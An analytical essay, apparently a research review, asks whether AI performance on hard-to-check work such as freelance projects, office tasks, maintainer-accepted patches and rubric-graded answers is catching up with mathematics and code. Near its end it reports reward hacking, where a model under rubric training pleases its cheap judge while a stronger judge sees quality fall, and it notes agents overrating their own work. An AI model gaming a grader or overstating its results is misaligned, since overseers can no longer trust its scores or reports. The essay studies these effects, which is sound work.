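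Leaving ambiguous requests out of the count, however, would remove some of the judgment that tests of messy work are supposed to measure, because a good colleague would ask what the person meant. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tested coding agents on tasks with missing details and found that they had learned to ask good questions, but not when to ask them.

Naam's reading also depends on the tasks staying equally hard. The average researcher at OpenAI ran about half an agent-workday per day in May and 5.7 by October, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous agent work. Help Net Security describes researchers giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks over the year. Even among tasks that would take humans about equally long, those in October may well have been less familiar or less clearly specified than those in March. That would hide real progress,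 whereas giving agents more of what they already do well would exaggerate it.

Naam makes a good case that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do unsupervised in AI research. The case that the gap is growing is weaker, because it relies mostly on one company's data over a few months, the threshold is sensitive to bad requests, and nobody held the mix of tasks fixed.

### Freelance projects

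Outside the AI companies, the Remote Labor Index shows the fastest rise on messy work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

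When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The best score has doubled about every three months.

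The abstract of Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* cited the index's early 2.5% result as evidence that AI was advancing quickly where correctness was easy to check and slowly elsewhere. A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI barely improves at work that has no automatic checker.

It's less clear that the index is catching up with benchmarks. Doubling a success rate is different from doubling a time horizon, and it can't continue past 100%. A pass/fail score can also rise sharply when steadily improving models start to meet a high standard. Much of the recent rise also depends on a single model. The second-best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

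In July, the Center for AI Safety also gave the new models stronger supporting software, including a tool for operating desktop programs. It added a second agent that reviews each deliverable the way a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises the work. Some of the increase since 2025 therefore comes from these changes, and older models might have scored higher with them.

Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and the Center for AI Safety found that criticism from the reviewing agent improved the results. Redwood Research's post attributed much of the gap in performance to models being able to check themselves on some tasks and not on others. The reviewing agent provides part of the missing check on work that has no tests.

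That check is still much worse than a person's. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match the human pass rate for four older models, 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated judge can help show which model is better. But anyone using it to measure progress would have seen more than twice the true improvement and might have concluded that AI was catching up.

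In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. To notice these flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry, and agents are still poor at operating such software.

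Many parts of the projects are easy to check once someone has opened the files, and nobody has to work out what the client should have asked for. In one project, the client wanted an existing ring redesigned with a differently cut stone, and a grader can see whether the stone has the right cut. It takes more judgment to tell whether the ring looks professionally made, but graders can compare it with one that does.

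According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents do best at sound effects, images such as logos, written reports, and finding and organising data. They struggle most when many files have to be consistent, as in the drawings for a house, and they often fail at programming projects. A program could test much of that programming work, whereas judging a logo is largely a matter of taste, so, as with OpenAI's tasks, the work that is hardest to check isn't always the hardest for agents. The number of parts that have to fit together also seems to affect difficulty a great deal.

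The lag formula doesn't work for the Remote Labor Index. Success rates stay flat or rise slightly as tasks take humans longer, so the index doesn't yield a time horizon. Agents can finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. METR (2026) likewise warns that time horizons don't suit every set of tasks.

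### Office work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025, covers tasks such as legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts from 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks. Expert graders compared a model's output with a person's without knowing which was which. OpenAI's models went from winning roughly 10% of these comparisons to 35% in a year, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals.

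A few weeks later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Both tests use real kinds of work and human graders, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks. GDPval tasks include all the context in the instructions and ask for one document or file, while a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may need several pieces of software and dozens of files that are consistent with each other. Models did less well on GDPval in occupations that depend on inferring what people leave unsaid or building relationships over time. Near-parity with professionals on GDPval in 2025 was therefore real progress on expert-judged work, but the tasks left out most of the mess in that work.

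A program could check some of what GDPval's expert graders look at, such as whether a spreadsheet adds up or a report covers every point in the instructions, but the rest is professional preference. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but the Center for AI Safety notes that it agrees with the experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and that OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

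Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a similar test. They expect higher scores to accompany more useful AI, but think the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could take over whole jobs. The tests leave out some of the parts of a job that are hardest to verify, such as finding out what the client needs and changing course when circumstances change. Rapid progress on them is therefore good evidence that AI is getting better at producing work, but much weaker evidence that it is getting better at deciding what work to do.

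Newer tests cover more occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks, and most progress was continuous and broad. That counts against the idea that AI is improving only in mathematics and code, although they chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do.

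Some tests that resemble real jobs still belong on the verifiable side of the comparison. Scale Labs points out that OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, both rely on checks by programs. Progress on either would show that agents can carry out long, realistic tasks, which is part of coping with messy work, but the designers had to choose results that a program could verify as correct. Single scores are even less informative. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, from July 2026, reports that agents completed about a quarter of the assignments in a benchmark from UC Berkeley. Without earlier scores on the same assignments, that figure doesn't show how fast agents are improving.

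The test closest to the definition of this sign comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, so the organisation that set the standard also needed the results. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of those two, Fable 5.2, also leads the Remote Labor Index.

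That result tempers the 41.3% figure but doesn't contradict it. A client can throw away a bad logo and keep the next one, while an employer needs someone who does consistently good work. The best models still fell short of Epoch's standard in November 2026, but the result doesn't show how fast they were approaching it.

### Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

Most of these comparisons use different sets of tasks, so differences in checkability get mixed up with differences in length, software and human completion times. METR avoided that problem by having the same work judged in two ways. SWE-bench gives a model a reported fault in a real open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's proposed changes. METR asked whether the maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, would accept changes that pass the tests. About half would not have been good enough,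 according to a review of METR's work on the software blog emptysqua.re.

Automated tests can show that a bug is gone and that the tested features still work. They are much worse at measuring whether the new code is readable, fits the rest of the project, or fixes the cause rather than the symptom. Maintainers care about these qualities because they will have to work with the code for years. So even in programming, the standard example of a verifiable field, roughly half the solutions that pass the tests fail when maintainers judge them.

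This affects the verifiable side of the comparison too. If a model passes the tests on 80% of problems and maintainers would accept half of those patches, its rate of usable work is 40%. If that share stayed at half for every generation of models, usable work would grow at the same proportional rate as test scores. AI is catching up only if the accepted share rises from one generation to the next. The share could also fall, if training on automatic tests taught models to pass them at the expense of other qualities that maintainers want.

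A rejected patch may still be useful. Human programmers also have patches sent back, and they usually fix them after reading the reviewer's comments. An agent that could do the same might turn many rejections into accepted work within minutes. The maintainers' standard is also stricter than some AI research requires. Code for an experiment that will run once can be ugly as long as it computes the right thing, so an AI company could get a lot of research done with patches that no maintainer would accept. Code that the company keeps building on, such as its training and serving systems, needs a higher standard because small faults accumulate. OpenAI's agents still need human help with most tasks on such systems.

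## Transfer from mathematics and code training to judgment

Nobody has written an automatic check for everything a maintainer wants from a patch. A model might still learn to satisfy maintainers if training on problems that do have checks also improved its judgment. Such transfer would be the most important sign that hard-to-verify skills are catching up, because AI developers could then improve a model's judgment without being able to grade it.

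Direct training requires a separate way to score each kind of work, such as legal advice, research proposals or negotiations, and a model that learns from human scores also learns the scorers' mistakes. Transfer avoids both problems. It could improve many kinds of judgment at once, including kinds that no developer meant to teach, and its speed would depend mainly on how much computing power went into mathematics and code. Strong transfer would leave little reason to believe the second premise of the buffer argument.

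Toner's best guess lies in between. She thinks training on checkable tasks may not give a model good judgment directly, but may help it learn so quickly that hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples are enough to teach it a new kind of work. She is unsure whether one set of examples would cover everything a personal assistant does, or whether developers would need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

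### Why judgment might improve, and why it might not

The main argument for transfer is that models learn general habits. Toner's examples are noticing a mistake, going back to try again, and breaking a problem into parts. A model that learned these habits by solving equations could use them to plan an experiment.

Two 2026 studies suggest that reasoning habits carry over between subjects. In one, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a small model extra training on logic puzzles, with no mathematics, and raised its ceiling on hard mathematics problems from 16% to 36%. They also labelled the steps in the model's reasoning and found that imitating puzzle solutions had taught it a repertoire of moves. Reinforcement learning then made it propose hypotheses and backtrack less often, until the researchers changed the method to restore these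 moves. Reinforcement learning can therefore weaken the habits that are supposed to transfer.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a model trained on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and managing calendars, got better at software engineering. The paper attributes this to shared habits for managing long tasks, since a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 steps with software tools. But a program graded every office task, so both studies show transfer from one checkable subject to another.

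Reasoning habits learned from mathematics and code may depend on having answers that can be checked. A wrong turn in mathematics often leads to a contradiction or an absurd number, and a model can learn to backtrack when it sees one. A badly chosen research question leads to no contradiction, so a model that is good at correcting mistakes could still miss it. Training also rewards shortcuts that work only when there is a definite answer, such as trying every possibility.

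Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show mathematically how such training could make a model worse at other tasks. They assume that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training problem, the chance of choosing a strategy on a new task is proportional to:

Old chance on the new task × (change factor on the training problem)^c

The change factor is the strategy's chance after training divided by its chance before. The exponent c measures how similar the two problems look to the model.

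Suppose a model can either search for an exact answer or weigh competing considerations, and does each half the time on a new task. Training on a mathematics problem raises its chance of searching on that problem from 20% to 80%, a factor of 4, and cuts its chance of weighing from 80% to 20%, a factor of 1/4. If these factors carry over to the new task raised to the power c, and c is 0.5, they become 2 and 1/2. Multiplying the original 50% chances by them gives 1 for searching and 0.25 for weighing, a ratio of 4 to 1, so the model now searches 80% of the time. That helps if the new task needs searching, but if only weighing works, the model now uses the right strategy 20% of the time instead of 50%.

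The pattern is less clear-cut in real models, but Cheng and colleagues did find that training on mathematics somewhat narrowed the range of strategies a model used. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after the training, and the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's answers to that question.

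### The experiment that would show transfer

To test for transfer, a developer would train a model only on mathematics or code and hold everything else fixed. Experts would then grade unrelated open-ended work, such as research proposals, from both the original and trained versions, without knowing which version produced each piece.

Training two more copies of the model would make the result easier to interpret. One, trained directly on the open-ended work, would show how much improvement was possible. The other, trained on trivial checkable exercises, would show how much of the gain came from just learning to give complete, well-presented answers.

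The result can be expressed as a transfer ratio:

Transfer ratio = normalised gain on hard-to-verify tasks / normalised gain on verifiable tasks

A normalised gain is the model's improvement divided by the gap between its starting score and a reference score. The reference must be defined the same way for verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks, for example as an expert's score or the score after direct training.

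For example, suppose experts score 90% on a mathematics test and 80% on research proposals, and a model starts 50 points below them on each, at 40% and 30%. Training raises its mathematics score to 70%, a normalised gain of 30/50 = 0.6. Its proposal score rises to 36%, a normalised gain of 6/50 = 0.12. The transfer ratio is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2.

Any ratio above zero means that judgment improved. If transfer were the only source of better judgment, judgment would keep pace with verifiable skills at a ratio of 1 and catch up only at a higher ratio. With both gains measured in doublings of a time horizon, the ratio would equal Dv/Df in the lag formula, so at a ratio of 0.2 the lag would grow by 0.8 months every month.

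### The 2025 studies and their answer keys

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early study, examined more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried more of their improvement over to other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

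They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four "non-reasoning" tests from 45.7% to 53.2%. Training it to imitate a larger model's full reasoning lowered the average to 21.1%.

The four tests cover answering questions in a conversation (CoQA), common sense, following instructions and recognising fabricated statements. Huan and colleagues scored them all by accuracy, so the study tested whether mathematics training helps with other questions that have right answers.

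Its summary figure, the Transferability Index, resembles the transfer ratio but divides each gain by the starting score, which gives tests with low starting scores far more weight. The model's rise on CoQA from 10% to 28.2% counts as a gain of 182%, nearly 90% of the total for the four tests. A starting score that low may mean the untrained model didn't answer in the expected form, rather than that it couldn't understand the questions.

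In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues repeated the training with the same 48,000 mathematics problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. Applying Huan and colleagues' formula to both studies, with and without CoQA, gives these results. The two studies used slightly different mathematics tests.

| Model trained on mathematics | Index with all four tests | Index without CoQA |
|---|---|---|
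| Qwen3-14B, Huan and colleagues | 29% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B, Cheng and colleagues | 125% | −1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Cheng and colleagues | 100% | −53% |

Without CoQA, almost none of the apparent transfer remains. Gemma's figures are exaggerated in both columns because the formula divides by its gain in mathematics, which was barely above zero. But its scores on the other three tests did fall.

The two studies disagree about the direction of some effects. After mathematics training, Qwen3-14B's score for following instructions rose from 69.2% to 70.0% in the first study and fell from 66.2% to 59.6% in the second. Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen got worse on a test of using software tools while Gemma improved, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another. They scored every test automatically.

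*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions their developers had started from. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on a group of tests covering fact-checking as well as law, medicine and finance, which might seem closer to judgment. In a controlled follow-up, Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It improved at mathematics and code but got worse at the professional tests. The difference between the two grew with further training before levelling off.

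This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. The small model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, so it may have had the useful habits from the start. The professional tests also require a lot of knowledge that solving equations can't teach, such as what a drug does. Because the tests are graded against answer keys, a model could fail them for lack of facts even while its judgment was improving.

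*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a third study, helps explain why transfer varies so much. It trained models on one of six subjects and then tested them on the others. Performance in mathematics, code and science readily improved after training on other subjects, and all three are well covered in pretraining data. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities that models already have, transfer to research judgment depends on how much of that judgment they learned in pretraining. They may have learned rather little, because published papers mostly record the ideas that worked and leave out how researchers chose which ideas to pursue.

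### The closest test so far

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closest to the ideal experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no previous chat training, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. One copy solved competition mathematics problems, and an automatic checker graded its answers. Another responded to ordinary chat requests, and its responses were scored by a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. On the two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compared the copies' answers with another model's.

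| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the 56.9 points gained by training directly on chat. On Arena-Hard, the figure was 71%. The normalised gain on mathematics is 1 by definition, so the transfer ratios are 0.45 and 0.71. The ratios are similar for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, at 0.43 and 0.59.

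These high figures probably overstate how much more mathematics training would improve a leading model's judgment. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained to chat, and almost any reinforcement learning might have taught it to stay on topic and finish its answer. Chat training, after all, improved its mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Yin and colleagues ruled out formatting as the main reason for the mathematics gains, since most of the errors that disappeared were reasoning errors, but they have no such breakdown for the open-ended tests.

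The graders were also models, not experts, and ordinary chat requests rarely need the judgment used to choose a research direction. The ratio also depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded AlpacaEval instead, the two trained copies scored 8.9% and 21.9%, so the ratio could be at most 0.41, even if the untrained model would have scored zero.

A more serious problem for transfer is that the gains seem to level off. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model with 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, and it reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. If the comparison is fair despite the different training recipes, training on mathematics gives a base model one large improvement in open-ended answers and little afterwards. Leading models have presumably had that improvement already, so their ratio for the next round of training could be close to zero.

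Reasoning helps with open-ended requests when the reward suits them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that models trained to think before answering such requests beat baselines on chat by 3 to 8 points. The plateau may therefore come more from what automatic checkers reward than from the habits models learn.

### How many checkable examples replace a direct one?

Weak transfer could still be useful if checkable examples were easy enough to produce. Two participants in an online discussion estimated how strong the transfer would be, though neither estimate came from an experiment. One guessed that matching direct training on a hard-to-check task, such as comparing the clarity of two proofs, would most likely take 3 to 10 times as many examples from a closely related checkable task, such as solving Olympiad problems. This participant also expected diminishing returns.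 The other expected less than 10% of the proportional improvement to carry over to tasks without a checker.

In Yin and colleagues' results, training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score to 34.8%, compared with 29.9% from 5,000 mathematics problems. Roughly, then, each chat prompt raised the score at least as much as five mathematics problems, which fits the guess.

At that rate, transfer might still save money. If an expert's grade cost 100 times as much as an automatic one, a developer could use ten times as many examples and still save 90% on grading. But training on 3,000 chat prompts raised the score to 46.4%, and General-Reasoner-4B did not come close to that with 230,000 checkable questions. A multiplier between 3 and 10 can't account for that gap, so the guess may hold for the first gains but not for later ones.

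### The Olympiad dispute

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which required full proofs. Staff presented this as progress on hard-to-verify tasks. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that such proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade.

Critics replied that proofs are still checkable, because someone can in principle translate them into a formal language and run them through a proof checker. They argued that the model might have learned to do something similar internally, which wouldn't help it decide which theorem is worth proving. They also cited AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, systems built for mathematics, as evidence that success at the Olympiad doesn't require general intelligence.

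The result was still an advance, because OpenAI's models had previously been much better at problems with a numerical answer than at proofs. Grading a proof takes more work than comparing two numbers, even if "hours" is an exaggeration. But experts agree on what a correct proof is. The Olympiad is therefore evidence that AI can make progress when checking is laborious, but it provides little evidence about work where the standard is contested or where experts share the same mistake.

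It isn't clear that the result involved transfer, either. OpenAI said that its method was not specific to the task, but the model could still have practised on proofs. If it did, and a judge model graded them, its success came from direct training. If it practised only on other things, the medal would be good evidence of transfer, at least within mathematics.

### Uniform progress and secret training data

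Released models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, claims that every capability the company can measure has "followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord objected to this claim of uniform progress that month.

Anthropic's own evidence gives the objection some support, because the company reports that Claude's judgment still has large gaps when it has to choose goals. Judgment could be behind verifiable skills and still be improving as fast, but Anthropic's measurements have no common unit for comparing the two rates. In a test of making training code run faster, which a program can check, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times in 11 months, doubling every 2.7 months.

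To test judgment, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models for the next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. With so few cases, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 percentage points, if we treat the two results as independent samples.

Success on the most open-ended coding tasks rose faster, by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%. But another copy of Claude decided what counted as success, and some of these tasks had a clear test. In Anthropic's example, an engineer asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude could confirm its answer by reproducing the crash and trying the fix.

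Even if Anthropic were right about the curve, equal speed would leave the lag unchanged and wouldn't show that transfer was responsible. Anthropic may have trained Claude directly on research decisions, or better judgment could come from more human-written text or more user feedback. Without knowing the training mix, outsiders can't tell which tasks belong in the numerator of the transfer ratio and which in the denominator.

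Toner describes the same difficulty with OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. The finished product would look the same whether OpenAI had found a way to grade such tasks automatically on a large scale or had needed only a small number of them because of earlier training on mathematics and code.

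Claude's progress in Pokémon is only weak evidence of transfer to judgment. According to a statement on the livestream of its play, Claude never trained on any Pokémon game, but that doesn't rule out training on other video games. Playing Pokémon also isn't a hard-to-verify skill, because a program can easily check progress in a game.

If judgment improves through direct training, progress should appear first in the kinds of work that developers choose to grade. If it improves through transfer, strategic planning could advance alongside mathematics without anyone having trained for it. An AI company could test this without revealing its training mix by training one copy of a large model on mathematics and code alone, then having outside experts compare that copy's research plans with the original's.

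## Training on open-ended tasks

Transfer would matter much less if developers could train judgment directly. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on 1,000 chat prompts improved open-ended answers more than training on 5,000 mathematics problems. But every answer to those prompts needed a score, and people can't score enough of them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical prompts with 16 answers to each, or about 320,000 answers in one pass through the data.

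A reward model, like the one Yin and colleagues used, is an inexpensive substitute. But Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Many researchers have therefore turned to judge models, language models that grade another model's answers, often against written criteria. If judge models worked as well as automatic checkers do in mathematics, we would have little reason to expect judgment to keep lagging. So far they have produced real but limited gains, which can reverse when training goes on too long.

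### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a piece of work. The idea comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, explain in their survey of how AI researchers use it. Training with rubric rewards takes five steps:

1. An expert or a strong language model writes criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight.
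2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program combines these marks into a weighted average, which is the answer's reward.
5. The program updates the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

With k criteria, the reward is:

Reward = (w1c1 + w2c2 + … + wkck) / (w1 + w2 + … + wk)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the special case with a single criterion, which a program checks.

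Suppose a parent writes that their four-year-old has swallowed a button battery. The table shows an invented rubric with four criteria and the marks for three answers. The weights are those Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to "pitfalls" (mistakes to avoid).

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to hospital at once (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
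| Explains that the battery can cause severe burns (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests taking the packaging along (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids advising the parent to make the child vomit (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Answer A meets criteria worth 2.2 of the 2.9 available points, so its reward is 0.76. The average reward for the three answers is 0.67, so training makes A more likely and B less likely, and has little effect on how likely C is. But if the model had written only B and C, training would have made C more likely, even though it never mentions the hospital.

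A weighted average lets several minor merits make up for one serious omission. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion, so C would score zero.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Absolute scores become less useful as a model improves. Once every answer to a prompt scores 0.95, the scores provide no basis for reinforcing one answer over another, just as when all eight attempts at a mathematics problem fail. A judge that compares answers in pairs may still be able to rank them.

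*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) sets each answer's reward to the share of these comparisons it wins. With four answers, the best wins all three of its comparisons and gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Comparing answers also means the judge doesn't have to keep the same standard across thousands of unrelated prompts.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and writes separate criteria for each comparison. Its judge model lists how two answers differ, turns those differences into weighted criteria, and scores the first answer against the second on each, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). If the first answer is much better on accuracy (weight 3) and slightly worse on clarity (weight 1), its score is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1)/4 = 1.25.

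Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires 364 verdicts for one prompt. Jia and colleagues instead pick one answer at random and compare each of the others with it. This takes only seven comparisons but makes the rewards depend on which answer is picked.

Comparison has a more basic limit, because it ranks answers without showing whether any are good. The best of four bad research plans still gets the full reward. A judge that must pick a winner will also do so when two answers are equally good, so training can amplify preferences unrelated to quality.

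### Judges that reason before they grade

Having the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a mark can also improve the reward. A judge that marks immediately may notice that an answer is on topic but miss that it never makes the required claim. Working through the answer first can catch such mistakes.

Yu and colleagues train their judge to do this with reinforcement learning. Several stronger models mark a set of answers, and the judge earns a reward when its marks match their median. The reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasoning, so the judge can develop whatever reasoning leads to the right mark. It reached 95% accuracy on criteria it had not seen in training. But because the judge learns from other models' marks, it also learns any mistakes those models share.

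In the same system, when a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, the judge only copies the relevant value from the model's response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The judge never sees the correct value or the original image, so it can't fill in something the model left out.

Yu and colleagues added rubrics to training with verifiable rewards and tested the resulting models on 15 benchmarks that combine images and text. The models scored 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points higher than those trained with verifiable rewards alone. Most of those benchmarks have definite answers, so the result is stronger evidence that rubrics can improve training with verifiable rewards than that they improve judgment.

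### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards in medicine and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, then judged answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained.

In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than a weighted average with fixed weights. Compared with a model trained on a judge's direct marks from 1 to 10, this version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

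GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't have this problem because the test has an answer key, but that also makes it weak evidence of progress on hard-to-verify tasks.

Gunjal and colleagues ran a further experiment that separated the benefit of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained models on some of the HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

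| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, a rubric alone by 8.1, and the two together by 12. So about a third of the combined gain depended on already having a good answer. Such answers are easy to get in medicine, but there may be none for a choice of research direction, so the 32.0% row is more relevant there.

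### The strongest results of 2026

The best evidence that such training improves quality comes from short fiction. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. This can work because recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing it. They tested this first by having the model write several stories and select the best one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated the selected story above a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when the model had more stories to choose from.

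The training starts with one criterion, such as plot, and adds another every 100 steps (a step is one update of the model). The newest criterion gets half the total weight. When training stayed on a single criterion for more than 100 steps, the model kept improving on that criterion, but its stories got worse overall.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. This is the only one of these gains that human graders confirmed, and the starting model was small. Only judge models compared the method with ordinary rubric training. On one fiction test, the new method beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, while ordinary rubric training beat it in 57.5%.

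The judge models didn't always agree. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average score than the starting model's when using a rubric (40.0 against 40.8). On a second fiction test, introducing the same criteria in three other orders produced win rates from 51.4% to 72.1%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

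Motwani and colleagues also trained a model on health questions. Its score on HealthBench, where a model grades answers against doctors' criteria, rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary rubric training. On the part of the test where several doctors had validated the criteria, the gains were 25.4% and 7.5%.

Pairwise comparison mattered far more for fiction than for health. Replacing it with absolute scores cut the fiction win rate from 73.9% to 55.7%, but cut the health gain only from 14.6% to 13.4%. Absolute scores work well enough for health because the criteria are often easy to check, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects. Comparison seems to help most where quality is a matter of taste, so it may also help train research judgment.

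The fiction model was still improving after 1,000 steps, while ordinary rubric training levelled off within a few hundred. The method also worked better on larger models, with win rates over their starting versions rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. If both patterns held for leading models, developers could improve the models' judgment by using more computing power, as they already do with mathematics.

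### When the score rises and quality falls

A characteristic failure of rubric training is reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well with the judge without writing better answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, a Scale AI paper, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded this during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, also graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions.

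In medicine, the two judges' scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

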